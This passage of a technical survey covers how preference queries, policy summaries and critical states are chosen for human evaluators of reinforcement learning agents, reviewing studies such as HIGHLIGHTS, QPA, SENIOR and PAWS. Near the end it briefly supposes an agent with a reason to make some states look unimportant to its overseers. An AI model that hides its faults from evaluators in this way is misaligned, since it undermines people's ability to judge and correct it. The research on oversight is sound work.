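The alternatives have drawbacks too. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts an incomparable pair as half a vote for each clip, which treats confusion as evidence that the clips are equally good. The ten people who labelled clips for *PAWS* had to pick one of the two. This keeps every pair, but some of the answers will be guesses. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers could also record "can't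 tell" answers and model when people give them.

### Selection by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues wanted evaluators to compare pairs whose answers the reward models could not yet predict. Each of their three reward models learned from its own random sample of the answers so far, drawn with replacement. Each model then predicted the chance that the evaluator would prefer clip 1 in every candidate pair, and the program sent the 10% of pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance.

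If the three models predict 90%, 50% and 10% for a pair, the variance is 0.107, and the pair is likely to be sent. If all three predict 50%, the variance is 0. Each prediction is then as uncertain as possible, but all three rate the clips as about equally good, so another answer would probably change the models little. Models trained on different samples of the existing answers should make similar predictions where those answers constrain the reward well.

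The method can miss the gaps that matter most. In the hazard example, a penalty on large weights would set the contact weight of all three models to 0. All three would then score contacts as harmless, so contacts would add nothing to the variance used to select pairs. Neural networks that start from different random weights are less likely to give matching predictions by accident, but they still can. If the pool contains no clip of a contact, no selection rule can pick a pair that differs in contacts.

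Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, which also depends on whether the answer would change anything useful.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compared two ways of choosing pairs of clips: at random, or by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about which clip was better. The comparison used 700 simulated answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. In some tasks, selection by disagreement did worse than random selection. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* later reported that elaborate selection rules often do only marginally better than choosing pairs at random.

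### Keeping up with the policy

Gathering all the queries at the beginning of training did much more damage in the 2017 tests, and led to the Pong agent's endless volleys. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent visits change as it learns. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early pairs of clips differ in points lost but hardly ever in points scored. This would leave the reward for scoring almost unconstrained and give a policy trained on it no incentive to end a volley.

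The normal procedure spread queries over training but placed more of them early. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. In Atari, 500 comparisons did, and the rate of new queries then fell to about a tenth of its starting level by 45 million frames. The Atari reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. This keeps the model up to date but discards answers about early mistakes that the policy might repeat.

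Asking for comparisons throughout training is not enough if the selection rule can pick clips from much older experience. Many newer methods need less new experience because they train the policy on a large store of past runs, and they draw their queries from the same store. The misalignment paper tested this in a simple task where an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the other. A program acted as the evaluator and answered eight queries in total, each comparing two five-step clips. Random selection and selection by disagreement both usually picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips led to much faster learning.

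An error bound offers some intuition for this. Suppose the learned reward is off by at most ε on average in the situations that the current policy visits, and the training algorithm's own error in estimating Q-values is at most α. The average error in the policy's Q-values is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and α = 0, the bound is 1, while returns could reach 100 if each step earned at most 1. The bound doesn't depend on errors in situations the policy never visits, but it covers only how well the algorithm can evaluate the current policy. To improve, the policy has to try something different, and the bound doesn't cover the situations it then enters. Recent clips can correct a wrong reward in those situations only after the policy has entered them, which does little harm in a simulator but may cause damage when the situation is a collision with a real object.

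The proposed method, QPA, chooses pairs at random from a small store of recent runs, in most tasks the last ten. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement. The researchers compared it with PEBBLE, a popular 2021 method that selected pairs by disagreement from a larger store. With 100 answers on a simulated walking task, QPA reached an average return of 803 and PEBBLE 389, compared with 949 for training on the true reward. With 1,000 answers on a four-legged robot, QPA reached 670 and PEBBLE 491, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 300 for both methods, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

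QPA also trains the policy more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of selection. The researchers therefore changed only PEBBLE's selection rule on three tasks, and performance improved considerably. They also drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store, in case old clips helped to find better behaviour, and performance fell. For a fixed task with few answers, this is good evidence for choosing clips close to the current policy. But the tests measured only the return on that task, so they don't show whether the reward model would still be reliable if the environment changed.

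### Clips that look nearly the same

Choosing clips by disagreement has another weakness when the evaluators are people. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of gap in return between the clips. The smaller the gap, the less often their choices matched the true reward. They were familiar with the tasks, so newcomers might well make more mistakes.

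Mu and colleagues also argue that selection by disagreement tends to pick these difficult pairs. They assume that each reward model's estimate of a clip's return has a random error, and that the typical size of this error is the same for all clips. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the two returns are equal, so a given error changes the prediction most there. The first two rows of this table show the effect. In the third row, the difference between the returns is large, but the models' errors are also larger.

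| True difference in return | Errors of the three models | Predicted chance that clip 1 wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, +1 | 27%, 50%, 73% | 0.036 |
| 4 | −1, 0, +1 | 95%, 98%, 99% | 0.0003 |
| 4 | −4, 0, +4 | 50%, 98%, 100% | 0.054 |

When the errors are equal, the near-tie has about 120 times the variance of the clear case. The third row has the highest variance, so selecting pairs by disagreement can still pick out clear differences in unfamiliar behaviour, where the models' errors are likely to be larger. The proof by Mu and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes errors of equal size.

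Mistakes on near-ties don't violate the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts answers close to 50% for them. They do waste the evaluator's time. In the simplest case, with one feature and one weight w, the standard measure of how much an answer reveals about w is

information = p(1 − p) × d²

where d is the difference in the feature and p is the predicted chance that clip 1 wins. If w = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a difference of 6 gives 0.09. A near-tie reveals little because the clips hardly differ, and a very large difference reveals little because everyone knows the answer in advance. The most informative pair is one where the evaluator picks the better clip about 92% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to look for the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict.

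S-EPOA first trains the policy, without any reward, to produce clearly different behaviours. It then favours pairs with high disagreement and a large difference in the predicted returns of the two behaviours. Mu and colleagues tested it with a program as the evaluator, which answered at random whenever the returns of the two runs behind the clips differed by less than 30% of the recent average. The share of pairs not answered at random rose from 33% to 48% on a running task and from 24% to 46% on another, but only from 36% to 38% and from 25% to 29% on two tasks with a four-legged robot. Even with S-EPOA, the program answered at random for more than half of the pairs in all four tasks.

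The test's design also favours S-EPOA, because the program fails when two whole runs have similar returns, even if the clips themselves look different, and S-EPOA looks for behaviours with different returns. However, people in a smaller test also found the pairs that S-EPOA selected easier to tell apart. They gave 20 answers in each of three runs per method. The initial training also contributes to the results, since it improved performance even when the pairs came from ordinary selection by disagreement.

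### Selecting for visible movement

SENIOR selects clips by how the robot moves, without using the reward model. It starts with random pairs of clips of a robot arm and measures how tightly the gripper's positions cluster, since a tighter cluster means less movement. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, then chooses those in which the arm moves in a different direction in each clip. These pairs are meant to be easy to compare, so that people make fewer mistakes.

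Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy learns from it, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. On one task, SENIOR with MRN came close to 100% with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. On a real robot arm, the policy trained with SENIOR and MRN opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the best of the other methods.

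These large gains can't come from fewer human mistakes, because all the answers came from a program that knew the true reward and never erred, even on near-ties. In a separate test, the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong and performance dropped sharply, so reliable answers matter. But that test doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes on the pairs SENIOR selects. Part of the gain comes from a bonus the policy gets for exploring states that resemble those in the labelled clips. The selection rule produced most of the improvement on one task, and the bonus produced most of it on another.

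A preference for movement can also leave few pairs that compare moving with standing still, so the reward for waiting is poorly constrained. This doesn't matter when the task is to open a door, but it could matter for a robot that has to stop when someone reaches into its path.

The two papers also report different results for QPA. In its original tests, QPA did slightly better than PEBBLE on three tasks with a simulated arm. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, both had an average success rate of 53%, but QPA unlocked a door only 28% of the time, compared with 52% for PEBBLE. In the original test of that task, which used twice as many answers, QPA succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 74%. Given such large differences, a selection rule's ranking in one paper is weak evidence of how it will do with another budget or set of tasks.

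### Using the same answers differently

*PAWS* draws its pairs of clips at random from a fixed collection of runs by four policies, ranging from poor to good, and instead changes how the answers are used. It starts from another case in which the answers don't fully determine the scores. If two steps always appear together in the clips, the answers determine only the sum of their scores. Scores of 3 and −1 then fit as well as 1 and 1, but a policy trained on the 3 and −1 as single-step scores would learn to repeat the first step and avoid the second.

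PAWS therefore scores each clip as a whole. It trains the policy to imitate the actions in the clips, and gives every action in a clip the same weight, which grows exponentially with the clip's total score. Moving score from one step to another then has no effect, because the total stays the same. However, a bad action in a good clip gets as much weight as the good ones, so the method suits collections in which each clip is consistently good or bad.

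With 500 comparisons, PAWS achieved an average success rate of 78% on ten simulated tasks. The best competing method reached 73.5%, and plain imitation of all the clips reached 57%. Using the learned scores for single steps instead lowered PAWS's rate to 67% with one type of network and 63% with another. With only 50 comparisons, PAWS was only slightly ahead of the best competing method, at 52% against 50%.

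Ten people outside the research team also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. The better version of PAWS succeeded at opening a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competitor. For pressing a button, the success rates were 57% and 55%, a difference well within the margin of error. With 500 comparisons, the same pairs and answers led to success rates more than ten points apart, so comparing selection rules is informative only if the methods also use the answers in the same way.

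## Showing the states where the choice of action matters most

For the delivery robot described earlier, only 10 of the 1,000 steps in a run are road crossings, where its two candidate policies differ. If a program picks 50 single steps independently and at random, the chance that an evaluator sees no crossing is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An evaluator would have to watch about 300 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crossing. Even one crossing is weak evidence of which policy is safer, because policy A fails at 2% of crossings and policy B at 10%.

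If all 50 steps were crossings, policy A would fail at one on average and policy B at five. B would get through all 50 without a failure only 0.5% of the time. Longer random clips solve part of the problem. If the crossings are 100 steps apart, a random 40-step clip includes one 40% of the time, so five clips show two crossings on average, along with 198 steps of pavement.

Anyone who knows this robot could tell the program to look for crossings, but for most tasks nobody has a complete list of the situations that matter. Researchers have therefore tried to find critical states automatically, using the policy's Q-values or the policy itself.

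### Three measures that disagree

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, and their definitions vary. Amir and Amir, whose summaries consist of clips around such states, use the gap between the best and the worst action:

importance = max Q − min Q

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average instead:

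criticality = max Q − average Q

This is what an agent would lose, on average, by picking an action at random instead of taking the best one. A state counts as critical if the loss exceeds a chosen threshold. Huang and colleagues also define a measure that needs no Q-values, the entropy of the policy's action choice:

entropy = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Under this definition, a state is critical if the entropy is low.

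Suppose the four actions in state X have Q-values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and −20, and those in state Y have 10, −5, −5 and −5. Three of the actions in X are about equally good and the fourth is far worse, while only one action in Y is any good. To calculate the entropy, assume the policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).

| Measure | State X | State Y | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
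| Best minus worst | 30 | 15 | X |
| Best minus average | 7.6 | 11.3 | Y |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 1.10 | 0.00 | Y |

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the Q-values. This variance is 168 for X and 42 for Y, which is consistent with the first row.

Which ranking is more useful depends on what the evaluator is worried about. State X is worth showing if the agent might do something absurd, and state Y if it might do something mediocre. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight road with no traffic. Most people wouldn't call this a critical state, but the driver could turn the wheel and hit a wall. The best-minus-worst measure would therefore rate almost every moment of driving as critical. Amir and Amir concede that their measure may make no sense in tasks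 with many possible actions, since no agent would consider the worst one.

One fix, suggested in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to weight each action by the probability that the policy takes it and then calculate the variance. This works for the empty road but overcorrects in state Y. The policy described above takes the best action there more than 99.999% of the time, so the bad actions get almost no weight. The weighted variance is about 0.0002 for Y and 0.007 for X, which makes Y look harmless even though a mistake there would be serious.

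Entropy can also mislead, because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always does the same thing in a given state, even where the choice makes no difference. Its entropy is then 0 everywhere, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving the policy a bonus for acting randomly during training, so that it acts consistently only where doing so leads to more reward overall. Even so, they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can get the bonus through quirks of the simulator. For instance, if the simulator caps the steering angle, a policy can vary its commands beyond the cap without changing where the car goes. A sharp turn that the car has to make would then have high entropy and look unimportant.

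All these measures give each state a number, and someone still has to choose how high it must be for the state to count as critical. The 2020 variance method fixes in advance what share of states to treat as critical, so it labels some states critical even in tasks that have none. A summary with five slots has the same problem, because it fills all five even if nothing important happens.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

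The algorithm that Amir and Amir developed, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation and updates the summary as it goes. In their experiments it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program adds the state and action to a running record of the last 40 steps.
2. The program calculates the state's importance from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five entries, the program adds the state. If the summary is full, the program adds the state only if it is more important than the least important entry, which it then removes.
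4. Ten steps later, the program saves the running record as the clip for that state. The clip shows 29 steps before the state, the state itself and 10 steps after it.
5. After adding a state, the program considers no others for 50 steps, so that the clips don't overlap.

The last rule can make the summary miss an important state. Suppose the entries have importance scores of 30, 25, 22, 18 and 12, and the agent reaches a state with a score of 15, which replaces the 12. Twenty steps later, the agent reaches a state with a score of 40. The program ignores this state because of the rule, and the clip for the 15 has already ended, so the summary leaves out the most important state so far. The agent will probably reach a similar state again in 50 games, but it may not if such states are rare. Recording all the games first and ranking the states afterwards avoids the problem but uses more memory.

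The five most important states can also be nearly identical. Amir and Amir therefore developed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose the delivery robot's summary contains four crossings with scores of 30, 28, 26 and 24, and a steep ramp with a score of 12. The robot then reaches a fifth crossing, with a score of 25. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the ramp with this crossing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar crossing, say the one with a score of 28, and leaves the summary unchanged because 25 is less than 28.

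This requires a measure of how similar two states are, and a poor measure leads to the wrong kind of diversity. If the measure counts differing pixels, two views of a crossing that differ only in the colour of a lorry may be further apart than two views that differ only in whether a child is in the road.

### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. They did this for all three pairs of agents and for three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, five random clips, and the first five clips of play, which are what a viewer would see by watching from the start and running out of time.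 The videos didn't show the score.

The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with first-seen clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a success rate of 60% to 78%. HIGHLIGHTS beat first-seen clips significantly for all three pairs of agents, but beat random clips significantly only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, whereas the weakest and the strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

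First-seen clips were especially misleading when viewers compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest pair to compare. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and viewers often described its play as risky. One viewer predicted that its turns would end its game sooner than the weaker agent's. Additional clips from the start of other games would probably have misled viewers in the same way, whereas additional randomly chosen clips would have shown how the risks helped the agent.

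The second experiment had 48 new participants and replaced the first-seen clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2. HIGHLIGHTS produced worse results on this pair than in the first experiment, which may exaggerate the difference, but it was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

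Viewers who got the hardest pair right often mentioned that the 200-game agent's summary showed a ghost catching it, so a single clip could decide the choice. Here the clip happened to suggest the right answer, but ghosts catch good agents too, and viewers can't tell from five clips chosen for their importance how often an agent gets caught. Amir and Amir warn that people may give such events too much or too little weight.

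Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so designers can't find out whether a summary is good by asking viewers how sure they are. For the one pair in the first experiment where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, viewers were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. For one of the other pairs, they were significantly more confident with random clips but no more accurate. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again made viewers more accurate than random clips did, but not more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

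The results are strong evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helped with these three agents, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because the method was tested with only a few summaries from a single game. Everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, while the random clips varied from person to person.

### Deciding when to take the wheel

Huang and colleagues asked whether critical states also help people decide when to rely on a policy. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed once every 700 steps on average and the second once every 640. (The car could only steer, so many of the crashes were unavoidable.) Judging by these rates, the policies were almost equally good, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle.

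The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of driving by each policy and kept the 10% of states with the largest gap between the best and the average action. They sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each, so the selection also favoured variety. The sixty participants were divided into three groups. One saw the critical states, one saw random states, and one watched a minute of continuous driving. Everyone saw both policies and then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations.

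People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the less trained policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the two policies. The critical-states group also agreed significantly more with the better policy about which states were critical. Some of the states that the less trained policy treated as critical were ordinary situations that did not require a particular action.

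The direct ratings of trust are weaker evidence. The critical-states group tended to favour the better policy on all five questions, and the group that watched continuous driving did so less consistently. The differences between the policies were only trends, except on the question about agreement. On the question about trust itself, the test of whether the gap between the policies depended on what people had seen gave p = 0.1. The study therefore shows that seeing critical states affected what people said they would do in particular situations, but not that it changed their general trust in the right direction.

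People who had seen critical states were less inclined to take control from either policy in critical situations, and the overall effect of what people had seen was significant (p = 0.006). Huang and colleagues count this as building trust. But the less trained policy still failed in simple situations, so it is not obvious that these people should have trusted it more than the other groups did.

### Important moments and likely ones

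The Pac-Man agents in the 2018 experiments chose among four moves, and their Q-values depended on seven features of the game. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on neural networks that learned the Atari version from the screen. This version has nine joystick actions, and the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values no longer worked well as a measure of a state's importance. Two of the three agents largely ignored some actions and had learned little about their effects, so the lowest Q-value in a state could be arbitrary.

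Huber and colleagues instead used the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 0.1 in state X and 15 in state Y. But this gap can be small even where the choice of action matters. "Left" and "up-left" often move Pac-Man the same way, so if the agent has learned the value of both, the gap is close to 0 even when every other direction leads straight into a ghost.

The three agents had trained on different rewards. One got the usual points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one got the usual points but an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either five clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or five random clips, in which common situations are most likely to appear. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, green overlays marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision.

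One task was to choose the better player in each of the three possible pairs. Without saliency maps, people who saw important moments got 2.1 of the 3 right on average, compared with 1.63 for people who saw random clips (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 1.5 on average, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the random-clip group. With saliency maps, people who saw important moments were right 71% of the time and people who saw random clips 65%, and the difference wasn't significant.

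The other task was to pick out the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and here important moments helped more. On the researchers' scoring system, people who saw important moments averaged 2.5 points, while those who saw random clips averaged 1.5. With saliency maps added, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. Both differences were significant. An agent that pursues only power pills may look much like any other agent when no power pill is nearby, which may be why random clips revealed its goal less often. The choice of moments mattered more than the saliency maps, which made no significant difference in either task.

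Explanations can also leave viewers less time to watch clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) added bar charts that split an action's Q-value into different kinds of reward. Because the charts take time to read, viewers who got them saw a still image of each important state instead of a video, so they lost the context that a clip provides.

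### Other reasons to show a moment

States with a large gap in Q-values aren't always worth showing. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that when Pac-Man was trying to eat, the most important states by this kind of measure were those right next to the food. Moving away from the food would greatly reduce the expected reward, but the right move is obvious, and these states aren't necessarily the positions the agent is trying to reach.

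*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) aimed to show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently for one step. In states with large gaps in Q-values, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path straight away. Videos of the original and alternative outcomes therefore looked almost the same, so the researchers switched to another way of selecting states.

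Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of criteria. They looked for situations that an agent encounters often or rarely, and for those in which its actions are consistent ("certain") or varied ("uncertain"). They also looked for favourable states, from which no possible next state is better, and adverse states, from which no possible next state is worse. Finally, they extracted sequences that lead from an adverse state to a favourable one.

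The criterion of certainty uses the same quantity as the entropy measure of criticality. Huang and colleagues take low entropy as a sign that the choice of action matters, while Sequeira and Gervasio take it as a sign that the agent has learned that part of the task well. Both interpretations can be wrong, because an agent may also act consistently out of a bad habit that training never corrected.

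The researchers tested the criteria with three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The second detected cars from so far away that it became too cautious, and it reached level 2.0. The third had such a large penalty for falling into the water that it never crossed the river and stayed at level 1. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary, most of which had four clips of about five seconds each, and judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed.

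The table shows how far people's relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' relative performance. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

| Clips shown | Ability to reach high levels | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
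| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence, adverse to favourable | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Seeing frequent situations gave people an accurate idea of how far each agent could get, but a poor idea of which agents needed help. Infrequent situations did the reverse, and a mixture of the two worked well for both questions. However, the summary with one clip of each type did badly and left people least confident in their answers, perhaps because it jumped between unrelated kinds of moments. A single sequence made people most confident and gave them a fairly accurate picture.

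Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that clips of only good or only bad moments mislead people. The table supports this better for bad moments than for good ones, since clips of certain situations did about as well as the best mixture. But in tests that judged the agents separately, favourable and certain clips gave people a very inaccurate idea of the level the overcautious agent could reach. Each kind of summary received only about 42 sets of ratings, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

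### Summaries in words

A written summary can cover far more behaviour than a viewer has time to watch. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world into text, step by step, and asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's policy. Such a description can include frequencies and averages, which a few clips can't convey. In one agent's summary, the typical run length was 15 to 25 steps, and the true average was about 20.

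The researchers compared these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, using answers from 192 people. After watching two minutes of an agent's behaviour, 75.5% of people thought the text was better for understanding it. In a second task, people saw either the text or the video summary and had to pick out the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents, though for one agent people were significantly more confident with the text.

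*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found nearly the opposite pattern.

This 2025 paper summarised the behaviour of whole teams of agents in diagrams. Twenty people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average with a diagram designed to show how the agents cooperate, compared with 3.1 with one from which they had to work out the cooperation themselves. Yet their ratings showed only a limited preference for the better diagram. A test of summaries therefore has to measure how much they help people, separately from how much people like them.

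Another disadvantage of text is that readers can't check it against what they see. Viewers may misinterpret a clip, but the agent did what the clip shows. Admoni and colleagues had six graduate students in the field watch the agents and write their own summaries. The generated text covered 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed 82% of the points in the text, with partial matches counting half. All the students who judged one agent rejected the text's claim that it frequently checked for walls. Some of the other unconfirmed points may be true, since the students saw only about two minutes of behaviour, while the language model received 50 runs.

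Describing behaviour in text also involves selection. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents an algorithm that sorts states into clusters and keeps the most common patterns in each, until they cover a chosen share of the cluster. It then describes only the features that all the kept patterns have in common. If the share is 95% and the delivery robot's crossings end up in a large cluster of pavement states, the algorithm may drop them because they are rare, much as random clips miss them.

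### When the agent misjudges what is critical

The most serious problem with selecting clips by Q-values is that the Q-values usually come from the agent being evaluated. A robot that hasn't learned that cars are dangerous gives about the same value to waiting at the kerb and walking into traffic. Because the gap between those values is close to 0, the summary leaves out the crossings, and the evaluator never sees the robot's worst fault. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise states people would consider important. This might explain why people in their first experiment significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the strongest agent, though another possible explanation is that weak agents have fewer skills to show.

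A faulty reward model makes this worse. In the earlier hazard example, where the reward model had learned no penalty for contacts, the detour is really worth 8 more than the shortcut, but a policy trained on that model values the shortcut at 2 more than the detour. A summary based on the policy's Q-values will therefore rank the junction lower than it should. The comparison that would have corrected the reward model was missing from the training data, and it may also be missing from the summary meant to reveal the mistake. Using the same Q-values to choose new training clips would have the same flaw.

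Huang and colleagues treat such omissions as useful information. If a self-driving car's critical states include no red lights, a viewer can conclude that the car may not have learned that it has to stop at them. But the viewer has to know the task well and notice what is absent from ten examples. In the researchers' separate study with the game Pong, missing critical states didn't lower people's trust ratings.

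Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. This helps if the agents have different weaknesses. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid traffic will give road crossings a high score even if the others don't. Combining scores doesn't help if all the agents trained on the same faulty reward model.

Another option is to measure the consequences of bad actions directly. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the true criticality of a state as the expected loss of return if random actions replace the agent's own for the next n steps:

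true criticality = expected return under the policy − expected return with n random actions first

A simulator can estimate both terms by running the agent many times from the same state. The result is in the units of the task, such as points or collisions, so it is easier to interpret than a difference in probabilities. Choosing n greater than 1 also helps with mistakes that an agent could immediately undo. In Pong, a single wrong move doesn't matter while the ball is far away, but a long series of them does.

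When n is 1, all random actions are equally likely, and the agent takes the best action, true criticality equals best minus average, except that it avoids the errors in the agent's estimates. In state Y it is 11.25. But suppose a weak agent takes one of the actions worth −5. The average over all four actions is −1.25, so true criticality is −5 − (−1.25) = −3.75. Random actions would do better on average than the agent, and a rule that selects only the highest scores would skip this state even though the agent makes a serious mistake there. Designers could fix this by also selecting large negative scores. They would also need to measure outcomes with something other than the learned reward, such as a count of collisions, or the reward model's errors would affect the scores again.

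The third remedy is to ask people which states are critical. The 2022 paper on varying step numbers describes a method in which a person rates how critical each state in a sample is, and a model learns to predict the ratings for other states. These ratings don't depend on the agent's abilities, or on whether it has a reason to make some states look unimportant. But the sample may leave out the critical states. If the researchers draw 50 of the delivery robot's states at random, there is again a 60% chance that none of them is a crossing.

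## Choosing the fewest examples that teach a reward or a policy

In machine teaching, someone who already knows what a viewer or a reward model should learn looks for the smallest set of excerpts that rules out every other conclusion. People who collect preferences don't have this knowledge, but machine teaching results show how much the choice of excerpts could achieve at best.

### The teaching dimension

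Suppose a delivery robot should accept parcels up to a certain weight, and the limit could be any whole number of grams from 1 to 1,000. If the limit is 640 grams, a teacher needs only two examples, because no other limit fits a robot that accepts a parcel of 640 grams and refuses one of 641 grams. A learner who picks the test parcels can find the limit with up to ten of them by halving the range of possible limits each time. A learner who sees parcels of random weights can be certain only after seeing both of the teacher's examples, which takes 1,500 parcels on average.

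*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of choosing examples for learning a threshold on a line. After n random examples, the learner's error is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the learner chooses the examples, the error is about 1/2ⁿ. The learner can't do better than this because the answer to a yes-or-no question can at best guarantee to halve the number of candidates. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, however precise the threshold has to be.

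Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this number into a general measure, the teaching dimension. For a class C of possible targets,

teaching dimension of C = max over targets c in C of (size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits only c)

The teacher may use a different set of examples for each target, and the teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the target that is hardest to teach. The weight limits have a teaching dimension of 2. For a rectangular zone on a floor plan, the teaching dimension is 6, because the teacher must show two opposite corners of the zone and one point just outside each of its four sides. For a box in d dimensions, it is 2 + 2d.

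Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner who picks a target that fits them. Without this condition, one example would always be enough, because a teacher and a learner could agree on a code. For instance, they could agree that a first parcel of 640 grams means "the limit is 640".

Some classes are very hard to teach. Suppose a robot has to cross 500 junctions, and the learner considers 501 possibilities, in which the robot either is safe at every junction or fails at exactly one. One example is enough to teach any of the faulty robots, because it can show the junction where that robot fails. Teaching that the robot is safe everywhere takes all 500 junctions, since each successful crossing rules out only one faulty robot. The teaching dimension is therefore 500, the highest possible for a class of 501 targets. Goldman and Kearns prove that any class with the highest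 possible teaching dimension contains one target whose removal reduces the dimension to 1, which here is the safe robot. A few excerpts can therefore show that a policy has a fault, but they can't rule out faults elsewhere unless the learner already knows how behaviour at one junction relates to behaviour at the others.

### From demonstrations to reward weights

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches an expert act and infers the reward the expert is trying to earn. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that leads such a learner to the right policy. They don't require the learner to find the exact reward, because infinitely many rewards lead to the same policy.

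They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with w as the list of weights. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted feature totals that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The Q-value of the action is w·μ(s, a). If a demonstration shows the expert taking action a, the learner concludes that a is at least as good as any other action b:

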